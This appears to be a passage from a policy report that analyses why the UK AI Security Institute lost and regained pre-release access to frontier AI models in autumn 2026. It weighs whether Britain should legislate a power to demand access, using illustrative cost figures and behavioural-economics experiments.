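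Because Fable 5.1 was on general release, AISI's testers could still try to break its safeguards, as anyone could. But they had no easy way to see what the model could do when it did not refuse. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic rated their cyber abilities as the strongest overall of any model it had released, so AISI lacked the version that mattered most for its work.

OpenAI released Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested it, so whatever stopped Anthropic from giving AISI access in early September had not stopped OpenAI. Astra was not obviously safer to share with foreigners, since OpenAI put its cybersecurity abilities at the company's "critical" level.

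British officials had another reason for concern, because the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

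#### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

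The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a model is unusually good at finding holes in software, a few weeks' head start lets agencies fix the holes in their own software. But that reason no longer applies once a model is on public sale, except for versions without safeguards. The official's other explanation was "because they're American companies", and the official called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

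It is unclear whether AISI did any pre-launch testing of the three models released on 22 September. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but had no confirmation from either company. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic said it had used outside testers "including" METR and Frontier Design. It did not name AISI, but the list may be incomplete.

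Not seeing Sol and Luna before release would have mattered less, because AISI would have learned something about them from its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented them as faster, cheaper models trained with similar methods to Astra. If AISI did not see Opus 5.5 before release, as well as Mythos 5.1, it had no advance look at either of Anthropic's September launches.

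#### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could now give Britain early access to their models "without running afoul" of the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's claim that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. In that account the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

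The British government publicly confirmed the news the next day. Narayan said in London that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

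The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, but the interruption may have lasted longer for Anthropic. The company released Mythos 5.1 without a British test 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and AISI would normally have started work on such a model before its launch. The interruption may have been shorter for OpenAI, because AISI had tested Astra in early September.

The table separates what named people or organisations have said from what rests on anonymous sources or inference.

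| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times report; de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Unnamed US official, unnamed person familiar with the matter, unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico's reading of events; Anthropic declined to comment |
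| AISI did not test Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna before release | Press reports, without confirmation from either company |
| The White House withdrew its request | Telegraph report; Narayan confirmed that access would continue |
| Narayan's lobbying caused the reversal | Telegraph report; Narayan himself credited close work with the US |

### Why access stopped and came back

The episode could mean that developers' goodwill failed, that a stronger government overrode it, or that the arrangement was resilient enough to recover through diplomacy. The refusal can fit more than one of these explanations.

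Suppose a developer expects to gain G, after costs, by giving AISI a model, and to lose K by displeasing the White House. It shares the model if G is at least K. In the earlier example of an ordinary model, a test was worth £4m and cost £2m, so G is £2m. If ignoring the White House carried a 5 per cent chance of losing £100m, K would be £5m and the developer would refuse. But a developer that saw no value in AISI, with a G of −£1m, would also refuse.

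The two developers behave differently only when the White House drops its objection and K falls to zero. The developer that values testing then hands over its next model, while the other finds another excuse not to. What AISI received after 12 October is therefore better evidence about goodwill than anything that happened in September.

#### Did goodwill fail?

As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic received only a request, which a company can turn down. It also bypassed AISI more than three weeks before the request became public. AISI had published its findings about Mythos 5's bad behaviour on 4 August, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model. A suspicious reader might note that a developer would do this to punish a tester for bad news.

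The rest of the evidence points the other way. AISI's August findings also concerned an OpenAI model, yet OpenAI let AISI test Astra. Anthropic gave METR, which had criticised it in May, ten business days with Opus 5.5 in the same month. Anthropic therefore had the time and willingness to let outsiders test a model before launch. In October it published its analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour alongside AISI's independent report, which suggests the two organisations were still on good enough terms to coordinate.

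The request was also hard to refuse. In June the same government had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models, so the company knew that ignoring a polite request could bring a much harsher response. Goodwill that gives way under such pressure may still be real, but it had not been tested this way before September.

#### Did the White House override it?

This explanation fits more of the facts. The White House asked both companies, and its stated reason was unrelated to either company's view of AISI. British testers lost access to Mythos 5.1 while American testers kept it. When the White House relented, the British government announced that access would continue.

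AISI had Astra before its release. If US officials applied their policy to "every new frontier model", that should have been possible only after American agencies had finished with it. They may have finished first, in which case the policy delayed British testing but didn't prevent it. OpenAI may also have shared Astra before the request arrived, or the official may have exaggerated how consistent the policy was. How much choice Anthropic had over Mythos 5.1 depends on which explanation is correct.

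The date of the White House's request would settle much of this. If it came before 1 September, Anthropic was probably complying. If it came only after Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic had made the first decision on its own, perhaps guessing what Washington would want after the events of June. Letters or emails between Anthropic and AISI would also help, because they could show whether Anthropic offered another date, as a company that regrets a delay usually does.

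#### Did the arrangement prove resilient?

British ministers got access back within weeks without a law, a fine or a public quarrel. Narayan credited a recent summit, attended by King Charles, with bringing ministers and technology executives together. This success for persuasion suggests that AISI's limited power over developers can matter less when its government has influence elsewhere.

But the White House might have relaxed its position on British testing without any lobbying. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times noted that his long opposition to binding safety requirements seemed to be shifting. Before crediting diplomacy, one would want to know what British officials asked for, when the Americans agreed, and whether other allies without someone like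 Narayan got the same treatment.

Access also resumed too late for AISI to test some models before their release. The six-week interruption covered two Anthropic launches, on 1 and 22 September. AISI could test those models afterwards, but a customer or an attacker might have found a flaw by then. A body whose purpose is to find flaws first loses more from a short delay than most regulators would.

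Washington stopped objecting to developers sharing models with AISI, but it did not require them to share. AISI went back to depending on the developers, now knowing that a third party could interrupt the arrangement again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI "can no longer take privileged access for granted", which is hard to dispute whichever explanation is right.

On present evidence, the White House's intervention best explains the interruption, and diplomacy is a plausible but unproven explanation for its end. There is little sign that developers had turned against AISI. The episode suggests that a friendly manner is not enough to secure access, because AISI could have been as helpful as possible and still lost it. It also does not show that a threat of punishment by AISI would have worked, because the developers had a more powerful government to fear.

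### Whether a British legal power would have helped

Suppose Britain had already given AISI a power to demand access, backed by a fine. In the calculation above, the developer gains £2m from a test but expects to lose £5m by defying the White House. It would share the model if it expected to lose at least £3m by refusing Britain. A £30m fine with a 10 per cent chance of being imposed would be just enough.

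A legal duty might also help a willing developer in its dealings with Washington. A company that chooses to ignore a White House request looks disloyal, but it has a better excuse if it is obeying the law of a country where it does business. The White House then has to take up its complaint with the British government.

Mythos 5.1 would have been a difficult case for such a law. Anthropic was not offering it in Britain, so a power over models supplied to British customers would not have covered it. The power might have covered Fable 5.1, which was the same model with stronger safeguards, but only if Parliament had written the law to cover the underlying model and every version of it. AISI would also have needed to know about the model early enough to demand it, so the law would have had to require notice from developers before launch.

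An American ban would be even harder to overcome than a request. A developer that gave Mythos 5 to foreigners during the US government's ban in June would have risked breaking American law. If that raised the expected cost of sharing from £5m to £200m, Britain would need an expected penalty of £198m to make sharing worthwhile. A developer facing penalties of that size from both governments might prefer to leave the British market.

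British ministers would also have had to be willing to use the power. They had earlier put off their AI bill, apparently for fear of the Trump administration's reaction. In September they were asking that administration for a favour, so fining an American company for doing what the White House wanted would have been awkward.

A legal power would therefore have made the most difference with a model such as Opus 5.5, which was about to go on general release. As far as is known, the White House had only asked Anthropic to hold it back. With such a power, AISI might have had the model before 22 September, although getting it would have brought ministers into conflict with Washington.

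## Whether a legal power to demand access would cost cooperation

A legal power to demand access might have got AISI an early look at Claude Opus 5.5, but it might also have made developers less helpful with everything else. Within two months of the interruption, a parliamentary committee had listed the lack of such a power among the critical gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, while a cabinet minister thought a law could leave Britain with fewer models to test and to use.

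### The committee's case for a power

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026. It first heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee published its findings on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

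The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible and wants to protect it. But the committee says such cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

A power to demand access would help only with the first. The other two would need further powers.

The committee's list of ten gaps includes a "lack of statutory powers for model access", as well as a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Other gaps concern incident reports, the evidence developers should produce before a release, and their internal use of unreleased models. The committee wants the government to address every gap and publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. It also thinks Britain may need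 a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The events of the autumn strongly suggest that voluntary access can fail. It is less clear that a British law would do better, since the committee itself says that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

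On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), spoke at the Doha Forum, an international policy conference. She said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She compared such access with safety assessment in aviation and drug development, and wanted it to cover models whose weights anyone can download.

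Metreweli's speech supports early testing more clearly than it supports compulsory testing. The comparison with aircraft and medicines suggests a mandate, because the law requires safety assessments for both. But Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that she wanted testing to become the norm, which developers could in principle bring about without a law.

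Metreweli also compared AISI's £80m with the world's annual spending on AI, which she put at more than £2tn, or more than 25,000 times as much. A power to demand models would be of little use if AISI lacked the staff to test them. The latest Budget provided another £500m, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### The business secretary's reply

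Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a mandate on the BBC the next day. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. According to Constantin, he thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might take that step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". His argument has four premises:

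1. The developers of frontier models are abroad.
2. A British mandate would burden them.
3. They could respond by withholding their products from Britain.
4. Britain would then lose access to the most advanced models.

"Access" could mean that British businesses and public services can use a model, or that AISI can test it early. Reynolds seems to have mainly meant the first. Constantin also relays a Guardian report that officials fear AISI might lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator.

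#### Developers abroad

The first premise is mostly true. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and none of the other leading developers is British. Reynolds said that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported cars and medicines. This gives them power over a company's sales, but not over what the company does at home. If Larch, the invented American developer, doesn't offer a model in Britain, such a law doesn't cover that model.

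#### The size of the British market

The second and third premises depend on how much Larch would lose by leaving Britain. Britain produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's output. Suppose Larch has revenue of £20bn a year, 3 per cent of it from Britain, and keeps half of its British revenue after the cost of serving those customers. Leaving would then cost it £300m a year.

In an earlier example, a test cost the developer £2m for an ordinary model and £16m for an urgent one. If Larch releases five ordinary models and one urgent model each year, a mandate to test them all before they go on sale anywhere would cost it £26m a year. Even if Larch gained nothing from the tests, that is less than a tenth of what it would lose by leaving. A mandate would therefore burden developers, as the argument assumes, but the burden would have to be much heavier to drive Larch out.

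Larch could also stay in Britain and launch there last. Most of the £16m came from delaying an urgent launch by five days at £3m a day. If the mandate applies only to British sales, Larch can launch everywhere else on time and lose only Britain's 3 per cent share, or £90,000 a day for five days. With £1m of staff time, the test would cost Larch £1.45m.

A short delay to the British release is therefore more plausible than withdrawal. Customers might tolerate a delay, but it would defeat much of the law's purpose, because attackers elsewhere would have the model before AISI had finished testing it. Parliament could demand access before a model is released anywhere in the world. That would make the mandate more useful, but also more burdensome for Larch and more likely to provoke the American government.

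Larch might still give up £300m in Britain to discourage other countries from copying the mandate. This tactic would cost Larch less if a smaller country legislated first.

#### Conduct under European law

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the European Union, where the law already binds them, and 7 per cent in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites these figures as evidence that regulation is already slowing Britain's access to models.

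The figures also suggest that an AI law has a fairly small effect. Britain had no AI law and still missed or waited for 7 releases in every 100, so something else must cause many of the delays. The EU, which had one, missed or waited for 4 more in every 100, and other European rules, such as those on competition and data protection, may explain some of that difference. The figures also don't separate products that arrived late from those that never came.

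Developers have more reason to cooperate with the EU than with Britain, because the EU's economy is about five times as large. They might accept rules to keep their European customers that they wouldn't accept to keep their British ones. The evidence from the EU is also limited because the AI Office has barely begun to use its powers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have so far answered its formal requests, as one would expect of companies that intend to stay in the EU market.

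#### What Washington could forbid

The American government can stop a company from sharing a model even if British law requires the company to share it. Export-control law lets the government restrict transfers of sensitive technology, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced private models. The rule made exceptions for close allies, including Britain. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, but a future rule might not make the same exceptions.

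This supports Reynolds in one respect. A British mandate might annoy an administration that already regards some foreign regulation as a burden on American companies, and the administration could damage British access far more than a developer acting alone. But AISI lost access in the autumn without any such law, so access is not safe without a mandate either.

#### What Britain would lose

If developers did withhold models, the harm could be serious. Smith gives the example of a flaw that somebody found in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. Defenders need such tools at about the same time as attackers. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of an exchange in Parliament, records the prime minister saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in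 the previous six months combined.

Reynolds's fourth premise is therefore the strongest if the third is true. But Britain's customers and defenders would bear the loss only if a developer withheld the product itself. A developer annoyed by a mandate could keep selling in Britain and stop giving AISI any help the law didn't require. This is probably the more likely danger, because the developer would lose no sales.

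#### The government's other plans

Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with a clause his own government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, who opposes the clause, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models. Ministers could penalise companies that refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

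On 30 November the government said it would pass the bill. Its summary mentioned essential services, data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT, but not AI developers, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because Reynolds objected to a legal duty to test frontier models before release, whereas the clause would let officials choose when to inspect a supplier. A company might barely notice a power that officials use once every few years. But if legal powers over foreign developers are acceptable when power stations are at stake, it is harder to argue that any such power would drive those developers away.

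Reynolds may also have weakened AISI's position by arguing in public that a law would hurt Britain. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had assured Byrne in a letter published through the committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A developer reading that letter could fear that a refusal might lead to a law, but the business secretary's argument gives it less reason to.

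### Whether compulsion drives out goodwill

People who gladly do a favour may do only the minimum once somebody orders them to, an effect economists call crowding out. This could matter a great deal to AISI, because the most useful help is hard to write into law. OpenAI, for example, built special versions of its systems for AISI and met the institute's testers about once a week. Even a regulator that could order Larch to hand over a model could hardly order its engineers to mention the weakness that worries them most.

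#### The experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, and then six of the centres introduced a small fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and the fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy.

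A small fine for refusing AISI might work the same way. Larch could pay it, launch on time and consider the matter settled. But Gneezy and Rustichini tested only one modest fine, so their result is weak evidence about a penalty large enough to hurt a company financially.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied something closer to a power to demand access. In their laboratory game, one player decided how much money to give up for a second player's benefit, and the second player could first impose a minimum. Most people gave less when the second player imposed a minimum than when they were free to choose. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and found the same negative reaction, but it was usually too weak to cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

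Fehr and Rockenbach's *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003) reports the experiment most relevant to responsive regulation. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. When investors had no way to punish, trustees returned about 41 per cent of the tripled sum. When investors could threaten a fine for returning too little, trustees returned about 30 per cent if the investor made the threat and about 48 per cent if the investor chose not to.

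That comes very close to Ayres and Braithwaite's benign big gun. An investor who could threaten but doesn't shows trust, and trustees seem to have rewarded it. AISI cannot show trust this way because it has no threat to hold back, so Larch learns little about AISI's attitude from its friendliness. Larch would learn more if AISI had a power to demand access and rarely used it.

In the same experiment, however, openly threatening a fine made people less generous than having no fine available. An AISI official who began every meeting by mentioning the penalty would probably get less cooperation than one who had no power to penalise.

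#### How far the results apply

The players in these games risked small sums of their own money. At a developer, the decision involves lawyers and senior managers, who have to think about competitors and investors. If a company's managers feel no guilt about refusing AISI, a fine cannot reduce cooperation by removing that guilt. But individual engineers may well feel goodwill towards testers who have helped them, and they are the people whose candour AISI would most like to keep.

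Short and Toffel's field study of American factories also suggests that regular inspection may harm goodwill less than explicit threats of punishment do.

AI developers' dealings with AISI and the EU's AI Office offer a rough comparison. An AI Office official found the larger developers hesitant to share information, whereas Narayan said AISI saw almost every Western frontier model early. Developers may therefore be more open with a body that cannot punish them, but they had another reason to hesitate with the AI Office, which had asked for information that copyright holders could use in court, such as a summary of training data.

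#### How much goodwill a power could afford to lose

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off between access and cooperation. Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and willingly share nine with AISI, but withhold the most urgent one. AISI finds 10 flaws in each model shared willingly and 6 in each model it has to demand, because the developer's engineers help less. It would find 90 flaws without a legal power, and 60 across all ten models if the power made every test feel like an inspection.

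If AISI had the power but used it only on the tenth model, it would find 96 flaws, provided the other developers stayed as helpful as before. If they became more guarded merely because the power existed, AISI would lose some of the 90, and a fall of 7 per cent would cancel the gain.

The tenth model may matter more than the others, since its developer had something to hide or was in a great hurry. If each flaw in it were three times as important as a flaw in the others, the power would be worth having unless the other developers' help fell by more than 20 per cent. Nobody has measured how much less help developers would give, so anyone who is confident that the power would benefit or harm AISI is assuming a figure.

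### Four designs for a power

How much goodwill is at risk depends partly on who holds the power and when they can use it. The table lists four possibilities.

| Design | Who escalates | Against whom | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI holds the power | AISI | Any developer within reach of British law | Help beyond the legal minimum |
| A separate regulator holds it | The regulator | Any developer within reach of British law | Research and testing with AISI |
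| Only a refusal triggers it | Ministers or a regulator | The developer that refused | All access until a developer refuses |
| International agreement | Each government at home, and governments together through diplomacy | Developers at home, and governments that break their promises | Joining the agreement, and testing wherever no national law requires it |

#### AISI as the regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can oversee developers and enforce safety standards. AISI's own technical staff could then judge whether a developer had a good excuse for refusing access, and act before a launch three weeks away. This design would also let AISI show restraint most clearly, because the staff who request voluntary access would also have the power to demand it.

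But if AISI had this power, an engineer could no longer tell it about a weakness without also telling the regulator. American pilots faced the same problem before NASA began receiving their reports. AISI would also need lawyers, formal procedures and an appeals system, which could change the kind of people it attracted. The Commons committee regards access to talent as one of the foundations of AISI's work.

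#### A separate regulator

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. Another organisation would then hold the power to demand access, and AISI would keep testing models by agreement. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses regulators' testing of products before they reach the market among the problems with existing protections. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole AI supply chain.

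AISI would then stand between developers and the regulator, as NASA stood between pilots and their regulator. If AISI had to give the regulator everything it found, developers would treat the two as one body, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might not know when to act. AISI could report only refusals and serious, immediate dangers, much as NASA identified the person who filed a report only if it involved a crime or an accident.

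The officials in the Guardian's report fear that AISI would lose its early access even if the regulator were a separate body. A developer might not care which part of the British government had asked for its model. The regulator would also need its own experts and would have to compete with AISI and the developers to hire them.

#### A power that only a refusal triggers

Parliament could instead pass a law that takes effect only when a developer refuses to cooperate. If Larch refused a reasonable request from AISI, ministers or a regulator could make testing compulsory for Larch alone. The obligation could lapse after a year of good conduct. This is the closest of the four designs to the enforcement pyramid, because whether enforcement gets tougher depends on how the firm behaves.

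It also removes the free-riding that weakens a general threat of legislation, because a mandate would fall only on the company that refused. If access had a net cost of £4m and a mandate would cost £40m, as in the earlier example, Larch would cooperate if it saw at least a 10 per cent chance that ministers would act. If sharing an urgent model cost Larch £16m and brought £4m of benefits, the chance would have to be at least 30 per cent.

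A refusal would be hard to define. Larch could offer AISI the public interface two days before launch and say that it had cooperated. The law would therefore need a minimum standard for notice, time and depth of access, and developers might start to offer no more than that minimum. Ministers would also have to act quickly, or the power would apply only to Larch's next model. And they would have to decide whether it counts as a refusal when a company is only doing what the White House asked.

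#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, ahead of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office describes four "guardrails": people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. Burnham told Byrne that the experts might work inside the developers' offices.

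A G20 agreement could reach developers that British law cannot, because the United States and China are both members. Each government would deal with its own companies, and Britain could only press other governments to keep to the agreement. An agreement could also reassure developers that fear a different test in every country. If ten countries each demanded a test that cost Larch £2m, and the results were worth £4m to it in total, Larch would lose £16m. If all ten accepted a single test, it would gain £2m.

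So far the proposal contains no penalty for a company or country that ignores it. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so testing would stay voluntary unless governments passed their own laws. Byrne asked whether developers would accept the four principles, pointing out that Anthropic had blacked out much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. If they meant it, a binding rule might damage goodwill less than Reynolds fears.

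The United States would have to agree, though only two months earlier its government had asked developers to make British testers wait. Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, which may be a sign that the two governments have moved closer. Negotiations could still take most of 2027 or longer, and AISI warned Burnham in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option of domestic protections before the talks end. While it negotiates, Britain could therefore pass a law that applies only when a developer refuses access, and replace it if other countries agree to a common test.
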